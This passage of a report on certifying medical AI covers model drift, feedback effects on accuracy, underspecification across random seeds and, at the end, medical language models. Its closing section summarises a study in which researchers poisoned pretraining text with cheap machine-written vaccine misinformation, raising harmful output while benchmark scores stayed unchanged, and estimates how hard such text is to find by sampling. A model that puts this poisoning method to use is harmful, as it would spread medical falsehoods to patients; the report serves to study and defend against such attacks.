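| GRU-D, a neural network that also uses the gaps between measurements | 0.18 | 0.07 |

For the right-hand column, the researchers used expert knowledge to sort 181 measurements into 68 clinical groups, so that both codes for heart rate counted as heart rate. Grouping the measurements automatically from their written descriptions worked less well. Most models that kept the codes separate did not recover quickly after the switch. GRU-D began to recover once it had about two years of new data.

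Nestor and colleagues also tested the models with patients from all years shuffled together, as users of the public version have to do. The random forest with separate codes scored 0.82 on this test but averaged 0.76 on later years. With grouped items, the scores were 0.86 and 0.85. The ordinary held-out test therefore overestimated later performance most for the version that was most prone to decline.

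An auditor checking the dataset for consistency would have noticed the two codes for heart rate if the records ran past 2008. If the records had ended in 2007, the coding would have looked uniform, even though a model trained on them would soon have failed. The choice of how to prepare the inputs protected the models, and an auditor can examine that choice without knowing when the hospital will next change its software.

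### COVID-19 and a sepsis alert

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan Medicine paused the alerts from its Epic Sepsis Model. Nurses had reported a rise in alerts "at levels that felt untenable", according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter co-written by the chair of the hospital committee that made the decision, calls the alerts spurious and says the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept drift, because a fever that once suggested a bacterial infection could now easily come from a virus.

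*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted sepsis alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert each day. Three weeks after, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) did. The number of alerts rose 43% while the number of patients fell 35%.

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which sent home many of their healthier patients. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the daily share to 14% (953 of 6,634). Their absence doesn't explain the other 410 alerts a day, which could be false alarms or correct alerts for dangerously ill COVID-19 patients. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their figures can't establish whether the model had become worse, but they do show that the alert had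 become harder to use. Even an accurate alert may have been of limited help, because hospitals had designed their response to it around bacterial sepsis.

### Models that held up

Alerts did not surge at two German hospitals during the same pandemic. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied a community hospital and a specialist heart and diabetes centre, with more than 180,000 cases at each. They built separate models at each hospital for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury. They trained the models on records ending in 2017 at one hospital and 2018 at the other, then tested them on later patients up to 2021.

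None of the six models had a statistically significant change in AUROC between years. For kidney injury at the community hospital, for example, AUROC was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis but not for kidney injury. The shifts had no detectable effect on net benefit at the thresholds that mattered to the hospitals, so drift can be too small to change many decisions.

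These models had some advantages over Epic's first version. The developers trained each one on data from the hospital that would use it, and they removed inputs that usually appear only after a clinician suspects the condition. The test was also somewhat lenient. The labels for sepsis and delirium came from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, which don't record when the condition began, so an alert that came after onset could still count as correct. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, which made the models. The stable results may still be right, but an independent test that recorded when each condition began would be more convincing.

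Another model for kidney injury kept its ability to rank patients by risk through successive variants of the coronavirus. *Validation of a predictive model for hospital-acquired acute kidney injury* (2023) reports an AUROC of 0.74 among patients from the Omicron period, not significantly different from that at the start of the pandemic, and concludes that the model remained accurate. Its calibration is less certain. An index of calibration error, on which 0 is perfect, rose from 0.02 at the start to 0.08 with Delta and 0.12 with Omicron. These increases were not statistically significant, but the confidence interval for Omicron reaches 0.47, so the study could easily have missed a serious deterioration.

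Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee checked two models using scores from its live system. LACE+, a readmission model from Ontario that Vanderbilt had recalibrated for its own patients, showed no significant trend for two and a half years from January 2018. In the final year, ending in March 2022, actual readmissions may have begun to fall relative to predictions. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* points out that this could mean the model was getting worse or the hospital was getting better at preventing readmissions.

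The other model estimates the risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one who had either. In February 2021 the number rose to 136. The hospital had started to apply the model to a much broader group of patients, and among the original group the number was 22. Someone who saw only the overall figure might have retrained a model whose performance in the original group had barely changed.

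It is hard to tell from these cases how common degradation is. The veterans' models drifted over years, the Boston models broke when the hospital changed its software, and the share of patients with sepsis alerts doubled within weeks, while other models changed little during the same pandemic. Researchers are also more likely to examine a model closely after a known disruption, and the measure they choose affects what they find. The veterans' models, for example, would have appeared stable for nine years if the hospitals had checked only the AUROC. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a systematic review, mentions an intensive care model whose AUROC stayed above 0.80 both over time and at new sites. It also cites an earlier review that found studies of such models seldom reported calibration.

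### When a correct warning counts as false

A model's measured accuracy can also fall because clinicians successfully treat the patients it flags. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the other 900 would deteriorate. If clinicians treat every flagged patient and prevent three quarters of the 40 cases, only 10 flagged patients deteriorate. The share of flagged patients who deteriorate then falls from 40% to 10%, and the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flagged falls from 67% (40 of 60) to 33% (10 of 30).

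| | Nobody acts on the warnings | Clinicians treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Total who deteriorate | 60 | 30 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 33% |
| AUROC of the warning | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The warnings have halved the number of patients who deteriorate, but every measure of accuracy has become worse. Of the 90 apparent false alarms, 30 are patients whom the warning helped. If the treatment prevented every case among flagged patients, the AUROC would be 0.45, worse than chance. (For a score with only two values, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity.)

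A hospital that looked only at the right-hand column could not tell this model from a bad one, because it can't observe what would have happened to the flagged patients without treatment. The fall from 60 cases to 30 is a better sign that the model works, although a new drug or a milder winter could also reduce cases.

A model retrained on these records would estimate a 10% risk for patients like the 100. At a threshold of 20%, it would stop flagging them, so they would miss early treatment, and the 30 cases it had prevented would occur.

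*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated this loss of accuracy using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). The researchers varied how often clinicians acted on a prediction and how well the treatment worked, and changed the patients' simulated outcomes accordingly. They held sensitivity at 90% and measured the effect on specificity.

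A model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% in specificity after being retrained once on the altered records. If these are percentage points, clinicians would face 90 to 390 more false alarms for every 1,000 patients who survive. A new model for predicting death also had 8% to 15% lower specificity when the simulated hospital had already been using a kidney-injury model. This makes sense because treating kidney injury early also prevents some deaths, so the records contain patients who looked likely to die but survived. When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

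The ranges are wide because the results depend heavily on the clinicians and the treatment, and hospitals rarely know either in advance. A model that everyone ignores causes no feedback. Vaid and colleagues found no method of updating models that worked in every situation. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, they advise keeping track of which patients a model's predictions have affected. A developer could then at least separate patients who recovered after a warning from those who were never at much risk.

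### Retraining without feedback

Retraining can cause problems even when nobody has acted on the predictions. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) tested models that used glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict which weeks would have more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar. The researchers divided each of four datasets into six batches by date and compared ways of updating a model as new batches arrived.

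Models retrained on all past data, or on a random sample of it, had the highest and most stable AUROC. The AUROC of models retrained only on the latest batch fluctuated more, and differences grew between groups of patients, such as boys and girls or richer and poorer families. The original model, left unchanged, had a lower AUROC overall than models retrained on all past data, but it was not always the worst.

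The small size of the latest batch, at most about 30 people (a sixth of a dataset of up to 181), does not seem to explain why it worked less well than the random samples, which were about as large as an average batch, measured in weeks of observation. The random samples may have worked better because they drew those weeks from more patients and a longer period. So "keep the training data recent" is poor advice if it means discarding older patients, even though an auditor assessing timeliness might favour the newest records. The study is too small to show how far this holds for other diseases, and in Boston after 2008 the older records clearly contributed to the problem.

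Updating a model can also change the advice for an individual patient while the AUROC stays the same. Bilionis and colleagues therefore counted how often a person's prediction flipped between low and high risk from one version to the next. For a family managing a child's diabetes, a flip could mean a different plan for the week even though nothing about the child has changed.

### An accurate model that does harm

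Feedback can also improve a model's measured accuracy while patients do worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will survive six months, and treats only those with the better outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though it helped them most because their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

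In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with it and 20 without. If the fast-growing group stops receiving radiotherapy, 20 more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

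The model's original estimate for fast-growing tumours was correct, but it came from patients who had received radiotherapy. The hospital needed to know how patients with these tumours would do without radiotherapy, and it could not learn that from the estimate.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that using a model can harm patients without lowering its AUROC. They consider a simple case in which clinicians used to treat everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups by a single yes-or-no feature, and the mix of patients stays the same. Suppose the treatment makes the predicted outcome, such as survival, more likely in both groups, and clinicians now give it only to the group with the higher estimate. If they used to treat everyone, the lower group loses the treatment and its survival falls. If they used to treat no one, the higher group gains the treatment and its survival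 rises. The gap between the groups widens either way, so the AUROC can't fall, even though patients are harmed in the first case and helped in the second.

In the 2023 preprint of the same article, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out how to interpret a change in AUROC in each situation:

| Whom clinicians now treat | Whom they treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
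| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | The model did harm | The model helped |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | The model helped | The model did harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | The model helped | The model did harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | The model did harm | The model helped |

The earlier example of clinicians who treat flagged patients belongs in the first row, where a falling AUROC is a good sign. Real hospitals rarely fit any row exactly, because clinicians usually treat some patients and not others even before they have a model. The table is therefore more useful as a warning against relying on AUROC alone than as a way to judge a model. van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that Epic's poor results at Michigan might partly reflect a benefit to patients. That would require the alerts to have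 prevented many cases of sepsis, because treating sepsis sooner would still leave the diagnosis in the record.

They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it, its use has not changed the outcome it predicts. Either clinicians treat patients as they did before, or they have changed treatment only where it makes no difference to that outcome. They call such models useless for decisions, which seems too strong. If radiotherapy does nothing for patients with slow-growing tumours, a model that leads a hospital to stop giving it to them spares them the side effects and remains as well calibrated for survival as before.

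Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is a trial that gives a model to some randomly chosen clinicians and not to others, then compares their patients' outcomes. Such a trial measures the model's effect on patients directly, regardless of how its AUROC changes.

### What a certificate dated at approval can tell a hospital

A data-quality certificate for the 2003 veterans' admissions would have been just as accurate in 2012, because the records had not changed. Whether anyone could have used it to anticipate the drift depends on what caused the drift.

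An auditor may be able to anticipate slow changes if the training data cover several years. The auditor can plot how common the outcome was in each year, and a steady fall is a reason to expect the model to overestimate risk after it is sold. Even a clear trend may stop or reverse, so the auditor could state in the certificate that the model will probably need recalibrating, but not when or by how much.

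Before selling a model, developers can test how it handles a change of records system if their data include an earlier switch. They train the model on records from before the switch and test it on records from after. A good result would make the model safer to buy, although the next system may differ in other ways. No comparable test exists for a new disease, so an auditor in 2019 could not have checked a sepsis model against patients with COVID-19.

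In 2021, Vanderbilt extended its suicide-risk model to a much broader group of patients. If an auditor had previously certified the data as representative of the original group, that finding would not have applied to the broader one. The hospital could have known this from the certificate on the day it made the change, before measuring any errors.

Feedback is the hardest cause to audit. Before a model is first sold, an auditor can ask which treatments the patients in the training data received and whether the hospital plans to change those treatments because of the model's predictions. Those questions might have caught the radiotherapy mistake. If the developer retrains the model after it is in use, the original certificate does not cover the new dataset. A second audit would have to establish which patients the earlier version flagged and what clinicians did next.

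## Experiments that hold the data fixed and watch behaviour vary

In the cases so far, something had changed between the training data and the patients, such as the hospital, the records system or the treatment. A more thorough audit might in principle have anticipated many of those changes. In another kind of experiment, researchers train several models on identical data. If the models behave differently on new patients, a hospital could not have predicted its own model's behaviour from an audit of the data, however thorough.

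### Retraining the same model

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) sets out the method that later studies follow. A neural network usually starts with random weights, and training adjusts them as the network goes through the records in random order. The random seed, a number developers choose arbitrarily, determines both the starting weights and the order of the records. The researchers retrained each network several times, changing only the seed or a similarly minor detail, and confirmed that all the versions scored about the same on a held-out test. They then gave every version a stress test, which checks a specific behaviour the held-out test does not cover.

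A stress test can compare accuracy between groups of patients, such as people with lighter and darker skin. It can use data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as images from another camera. Or it can alter individual records and measure how much the predictions change.

If every version loses the same amount of accuracy, the likely cause is a mismatch between the data and the task. If some versions lose much more than others, the data did not determine that behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that one dataset and training procedure can yield many models that test equally well but behave differently elsewhere. They also checked whether the versions differed more than chance would explain and, where they had enough versions, whether the held-out scores predicted which ones would do well.

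In underspecification, two clues are about equally useful in the training data, and chance can decide which one a model learns. In the pneumonia study, by contrast, training favoured the shortcut because relying on a hospital's marks improved the held-out score. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates underspecification with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A model that recognises the animals and one that recognises the backgrounds both label every picture correctly. They disagree about a cow in a desert, but the dataset has no such picture. An auditor could find every photograph sharp and every label right and still be unable to tell which model training would produce. Ben-David and colleagues' error bound does not separate the two models either, because it gives the same limit to any two models of the same kind with the same source error.

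### An epidemic with perfect data

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example needs no neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, S people out of a population of N are susceptible, I are infected, and the rest have recovered. The numbers change according to

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately.

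Suppose an outbreak starts with 10 infected people in a population of a million and grows at a rate of 0.1 a day. The two pairs of values below both fit.

| | Short infectious period | Long infectious period |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1 day | 20 days |
| β | 1.1 per day | 0.15 per day |
| Early growth rate, β − 1/D | 0.1 per day | 0.1 per day |
| People infected on day 30 | 197 | 201 |
| βD | 1.1 | 3 |
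| People infected at the peak | about 4,300 | about 300,000 |

The epidemic peaks when each infected person passes the disease to only one other, which happens once the susceptible share has fallen to 1/(βD). That is 91% for the first pair and 33% for the second. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share of the population infected at the peak, 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD. The two forecasts of this share differ by a factor of 70, although a month of case counts could hardly distinguish the two pairs.

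The data in the paper's version of this example were as good as data can be, because the researchers generated them from the equations. The forecast still depended on the starting value of D in the fitting procedure. More early counts would barely help, but doctors could resolve the uncertainty by measuring how long patients remain infectious. Cleaning or checking the dataset could not have supplied that measurement, because the dataset contained a different kind of information.

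### Genes, cameras, skin and laboratory orders

In the largest of the medical experiments, D'Amour and colleagues used UK Biobank, a large collection of British health and genetic records, to build 1,000 genetic risk scores for pressure inside the eye. A genetic risk score adds up the small effects of many DNA variants to predict a trait. People often inherit certain variants together, so developers group these into clusters and use one variant from each. Each of the 1,000 scores used a different selection of variants from the same clusters.

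All 1,000 scores were about equally accurate in British participants who had not supplied training data, but their accuracy varied far more in participants whom the study classed as non-British. The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20), where 0 means no relation and 1 means the scores rank in the same order in both groups. A score built with the usual rule for choosing variants was slightly more accurate than the others in the British group but no more accurate in the non-British group.

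A low correlation is partly to be expected, because the scores hardly differed in the British group. A score that failed badly there would probably fail elsewhere too. But among scores that pass there, picking the one with the best British result is not much better than picking at random.

The researchers trained ten versions of a model for diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease in Google's Thai study, on images from the United States and India. They tested the versions on 287 images from a camera type not in the training data. AUROC varied more between versions on these images than on the 3,712 images of the standard test, and the smaller sample does not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two versions had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one, and a clinic with the new camera could have received either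 version.

The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten versions of a model for classifying skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. To see whether small samples could explain this, the researchers randomly shuffled the skin types among the patients and measured the variation again. Only type IV (on a scale from I, the lightest skin, to VI, the darkest) varied more than expected by chance, with p = 0.03. The researchers tested four skin types, so chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time, and they call the finding exploratory.

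The fourth experiment used records of 703,782 patients from US veterans' hospitals to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Doctors diagnose the condition from blood levels of creatinine, which staff measure every morning in most patients and at other times in patients who need closer watching. The time of a test is therefore a clue to how worried the staff are, much as an antibiotic order was in the first Epic sepsis model.

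The team trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three network designs. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on a measure based on the precision-recall curve. The researchers then shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and spread further apart. One version was far more sensitive to these changes than another that differed only in its seed, and most of the two versions' flipped decisions were for different patients or at different times.

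The test shows what the two versions rely on, but not how many cases either would miss at a new site, because no hospital shifts every entry in its records by several hours. In a preliminary check, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on the held-out test, which suggests that developers could remove this dependence without hurting performance.

These medical results support D'Amour and colleagues' claim that underspecification occurs in practice. However, the image studies had only ten versions each, and none of the experiments measured harm to patients. The largest effects came from everyday photographs. Fifty versions of one network averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between versions. On heavily pixelated copies, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

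### When retraining makes little difference

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, found much less variation. They assembled ten datasets on subjects including wildlife, satellite images and tumours, each with training data from several sources, and tested repeated versions of a model on familiar and unfamiliar data. They excluded two datasets whose tests on unfamiliar data used small subgroups, which make results more variable anyway. Across the rest, the average standard deviation was 2.0 percentage points on familiar data and 2.6 on unfamiliar data.

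Koh and colleagues suggest that the variety of training sources may have helped. But they also chose among models using a validation set from outside those sources, which contains information that the training data lack, so their result cannot show that broad training data alone would be enough. Low variation also does not mean good performance, since the models did substantially worse on unfamiliar data in all ten datasets. When every version loses about the same amount, testing one version shows roughly what to expect of the others, but that one test is still necessary.

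Camelyon17 is the dataset closest to this report's question. It contains images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the model's task is to identify which images contain tumour. Koh and colleagues trained models on images from three of the hospitals and reserved another hospital for the final test. Accuracy at that hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across ten random seeds, more than twice the average for unfamiliar data.

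*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data too, but it found a similar exception on Camelyon17. Models that were right on 95% of images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at a new hospital. These models had different designs as well as different seeds. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation, so the choice of design probably matters as well, and a certificate for the data would not cover that choice either.

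The problem with this dataset still appears in recent work. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) followed the standard WILDS recipe, with 302,436 training images, and selected the model by its score at the training hospitals. The model's accuracy was 96.6% on held-out images from those hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two hospitals. The error rate at the worse of these two was almost ten times the rate on the held-out images.

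Retraining with new seeds may also miss underspecification, so a developer who only changes the seed could wrongly conclude that the data largely determines the model's behaviour. In *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022), a network pretrained on another task hardly varied with the seed when trained on Camelyon17. The researchers then trained several models together, with a penalty that forced each to rely on different image features. This produced models that fitted the training data but worked better on outside data than models trained in the ordinary way.

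In other cases the seed may not matter. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) describes how researchers turned complex models for heart-transplant patients into nomograms, charts from which a doctor can read a risk. They repeated the conversion with three seeds, and the results varied by a hundredth to a tenth of the confidence interval's width, which was about 0.04 for AUROC. Calibration varied somewhat more. However, the study tested only the conversion and not the training of the original models, which stayed fixed.

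### Patients whose prediction depends on the seed

Two models with the same error rate can be wrong about different patients, even without dataset shift. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, cite a result that, under certain conditions on calibration, two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each is wrong. Two such networks with error rates of 10% would give different answers for about 10% of patients.

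Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image. Within each group of 50, the models differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. Models in the same group disagreed on 1.2% of images in the most stable combination of task and network, which classified blood cells, and on 50% in the least stable, which looked for cancer in breast ultrasound.

The 50% figure counts an image as unstable if even one of the 50 models disagreed with the others, and the ultrasound dataset had only 546 training images and 156 test images. Nearly all the models in each group were statistically indistinguishable on the paper's main test, but that test is weak. The best version of one ultrasound network was right on 90.4% of the test images, and the test could not have distinguished it from any version above about 78%. A stricter test, which compares two models image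 by image, separated many more. On that test, only 12% of the other models in one abdominal CT group were indistinguishable from the best. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from models that are worse, and a larger test set would identify them.

*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) measured how much one patient's estimated risk can change when a model is retrained. Miller and Blume simulated patients, so they knew each one's true risk, and trained every type of model 100 times on 500 patients. For people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the table gives the width of the range that contained the middle 95% of a person's estimates.

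| Type of model | Same training patients, new seed | New sample of training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard fitting | 0 points | 26 points |
| Logistic regression, fitted in random steps | 8 points | 24 points |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 11 points | 39 points |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 14 points | 49 points |

With the training patients fixed, all four types were right about 73% or 74% of the time, and accuracy hardly changed from one seed to the next. A hospital that checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect that one version could give a patient an estimate of 40% and another version could give the same patient 54%.

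Miller and Blume describe the effect of changing the seed as comparable to that of drawing new training patients, but with 500 patients, drawing new ones had more than three times the effect. The 100 samples were drawn from the same population by the same method, so an auditor would presumably have rated them about equally, yet a person's estimated risk could differ by as much as 49 points between the resulting models. With 5,000 training patients, the range for new samples shrank to 8 points for standard logistic regression and 15 for the larger network. An auditor can check sample size, which made a considerable difference here.

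Two versions of a model can give different risk estimates for a patient and still lead to the same decision. Miller and Blume so also calculated how often two versions put a patient on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. For example, if 30 of 100 versions flag a patient, 42% of the possible pairs disagree. In data from a trial of heart-attack treatment, where 7% of patients died within 30 days, the networks' estimates varied most for patients at high risk. Many of those patients were so far above the threshold of about 7% that every version would have classed them as high-risk.

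The choice of method can matter as much as the seed. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) fitted five types of model to the same six facts about 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. Ordinary logistic regression and a penalised version both had an AUROC of 0.84. At a risk threshold of 2%, the ordinary version put about 1,500 of the 4,941 patients without a clot below the threshold and missed about 2% of the clots. The penalised version put every patient above the threshold. One patient's estimated risk was 1.1% with the ordinary version and 2.8% with the penalised one.

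Developers can also make a model look better by reporting only the results from its best random seed. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a model for detecting the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Over five seeds, its AUROC ranged from 0.916 to 0.961 and its sensitivity from 79.6% to 88.5%. The main results table shows the seed with the highest AUROC. The researchers disclose this and recommend expecting the average AUROC, 0.934. If a developer reported only the best run, a hospital would not know to ask about the others.

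Which patients a model gets wrong matters a great deal to those patients and to a doctor who has to explain why an updated model has reversed its advice, though it may not matter to a hospital that wants to know its total number of errors.

### Certifying the trained model

A dataset's certificate applies equally to every model a developer could train on it, including those that perform badly with a new camera. Certification of behaviour must therefore apply to one trained model, meaning a specific set of weights, the software that prepares its inputs and the threshold for its alerts. Retraining, even on the same data, produces a new model that needs its own tests. D'Amour and colleagues likewise describe stress test results as "statements about individual model checkpoints", where a checkpoint is a saved set of weights.

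The data audit is still useful because it can show which tests to run. If an auditor finds that the training images came from four types of camera and the clinic owns a fifth type, the developer should test the model on images from that type. The AI Act covers the results of such tests in Articles 9 and 15, which concern the system's tested performance, rather than in Article 10.

One standard set of stress tests would not be enough. D'Amour and colleagues found that versions of a model that did well on one stress test often did no better on another, so they recommend building tests around the requirements of each application. Developers should test an eye-screening model on images taken with the clinics' own cameras in their usual lighting, and a kidney-injury model on records from a hospital that orders blood tests on a different schedule. They should also set the pass mark before they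 see the results, as Article 9 requires for testing in general.

When versions differ, a developer can choose between them using a few labelled cases from the new setting. Lee and colleagues train a network with two or more outputs, all of which must fit the training data while disagreeing as much as possible on unlabelled cases from the new setting. An expert then labels the cases on which the outputs disagree most, 16 by default, and the developer keeps the output that gets the most right. In experiments where a misleading clue matched the label perfectly in the training data, this method did better with four labelled cases from the new setting than two retraining methods did with 128. The method can only work if one of the outputs has learned the right clue. Sixteen cases can be enough to choose between two models but not to estimate an error rate, particularly when they were selected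 because the models disagree on them most.

Another option is to keep several versions of the model and give an answer only when all of them agree. Lockfisch and colleagues found that this generally made answers more accurate and less dependent on the seed. A person has to examine the patients on whom the versions disagree, so a hospital would need to know how many there will be, just as the Thai clinics needed to know how many images would be rejected.

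Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, want providers to search for models with similar overall accuracy, measure how much their predictions conflict for each person, and give deployers the results. A doctor could then be more cautious about a prediction that a third of the alternative models contradicted. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act already requires providers to report accuracy for individuals as well as for whole datasets. That reading seems ambitious, because Article 13 requires such figures only when appropriate and also allows figures for groups. The proposal is sensible even if the law does not require it, since a provider can carry it out with the data it already has.

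### Failures that stress tests miss

Comparing versions exposes only the errors on which they disagree. On some chest X-rays in Lockfisch and colleagues' study, the models agreed on the wrong answer. Developers can find such errors if they have correct labels, but the test labels may have the same faults as the training labels, as they would if both came from billing codes for sepsis.

Some patient groups are also too small to test reliably. The skin study had 109 patients with type V skin, too few for the researchers to draw a conclusion about variation between versions. Even a simple estimate of accuracy would be imprecise, since a measured accuracy of 80% in a group that size has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. A developer could report that the model passed in every skin type when the test had little chance of detecting a failure in some.

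Stress tests also cover only the conditions someone thinks to test, and a developer in 2019 had no reason to simulate COVID-19. Because the tests use stored records and images, they can't show how clinicians respond to the predictions. They would show the effect of muting repeated alerts only if the tester knew that the hospital planned to mute them.

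## Medical language models and data that pass inspection

The developers of the models described so far collected records for one clinical task, so an auditor at least knew which dataset to inspect. A large language model is a network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A developer may use one to build a device that advises patients with chest pain, but the model was trained mostly on text that nobody selected for that purpose.

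### Training data the device maker did not choose

A developer first trains the network on a vast amount of general text, a stage called pretraining. In later stages, often called fine-tuning, the developer trains it on example answers and rewards the kinds of answer people prefer. The result is a foundation model, which other companies can adapt to many uses. A device maker might fine-tune it again on medical text, then add standing instructions, a library of documents it can search and a filter on its answers.

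The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) says that foundation models are trained on datasets so large that developers typically can't know everything in them. It adds that the companies that build applications on these models usually did not develop them. A device maker may therefore have to vouch for training text that it did not choose and cannot see, and that the model's developer cannot fully describe.

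The criteria in Article 10 of the AI Act are also hard to apply, because they depend on a system's intended purpose, and developers gather pretraining text before anyone has a medical purpose in mind. It is unclear how a novel or a cookery forum could be representative of patients with chest pain. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but an auditor can't use a summary to check the text for errors.

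An auditor could still examine the device maker's own fine-tuning and test data as usual. A certificate covering only those data would be accurate, but it would omit nearly all of the training text and several stages of training. It would also omit the instructions, document library and filters, which can matter as much as the training. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) mentions UpDoc, a device cleared in December 2025, in which a language model conducts the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the medical content. That design limits the harm a flaw in the pretraining text could do.

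### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

The best evidence for checking the text anyway comes from *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used for pretraining. They had a language model write false medical articles, replaced some of the original text with them, and trained new models from scratch. Clinicians who did not know which models had been trained on the false articles then judged whether the models' answers could harm patients.

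In one test, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles that cost about $5 to generate. A model with four billion parameters (adjustable weights) trained on this data produced 4.8% more harmful content than an unpoisoned one (p = 0.038). In smaller models, the increase was about 7% when the researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens and 11% when they replaced 0.01%.

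The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the public benchmarks commonly used to evaluate medical language models, so those results would have given a developer no reason to prefer a clean model. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice exams, and a model can pass them but still make false claims about vaccines in free-text answers.

The effect is modest, and the models were small even for 2025. A behavioural test exposed the damage, so such tests did not fail in general. The clinicians found the damage because they read answers on the topics the researchers had attacked. A developer who does not know which topics an attacker has targeted would have to test every topic in medicine.

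An auditor would have had trouble finding the false articles by reading random passages. Each article had about 500 tokens, so roughly one passage of that length in 100,000 was false. An auditor who read 10,000 passages would have had about a 10% chance of seeing even one, and would have needed to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance. Checking where the text came from is more practical. Alber and colleagues found that about 27% of the passages in The Pile that mentioned the medical concepts they studied came from sources such as general web pages, where anyone can plant an article. An auditor could ask the developer to exclude or screen medical claims from those sources, although they did not test how well this would work.

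One check compares each medical statement in a model's answers with a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and treatments. In a test, it caught 91.9% of harmful content, and about one in five of its alarms was false. A device maker can use the check without seeing the training data.

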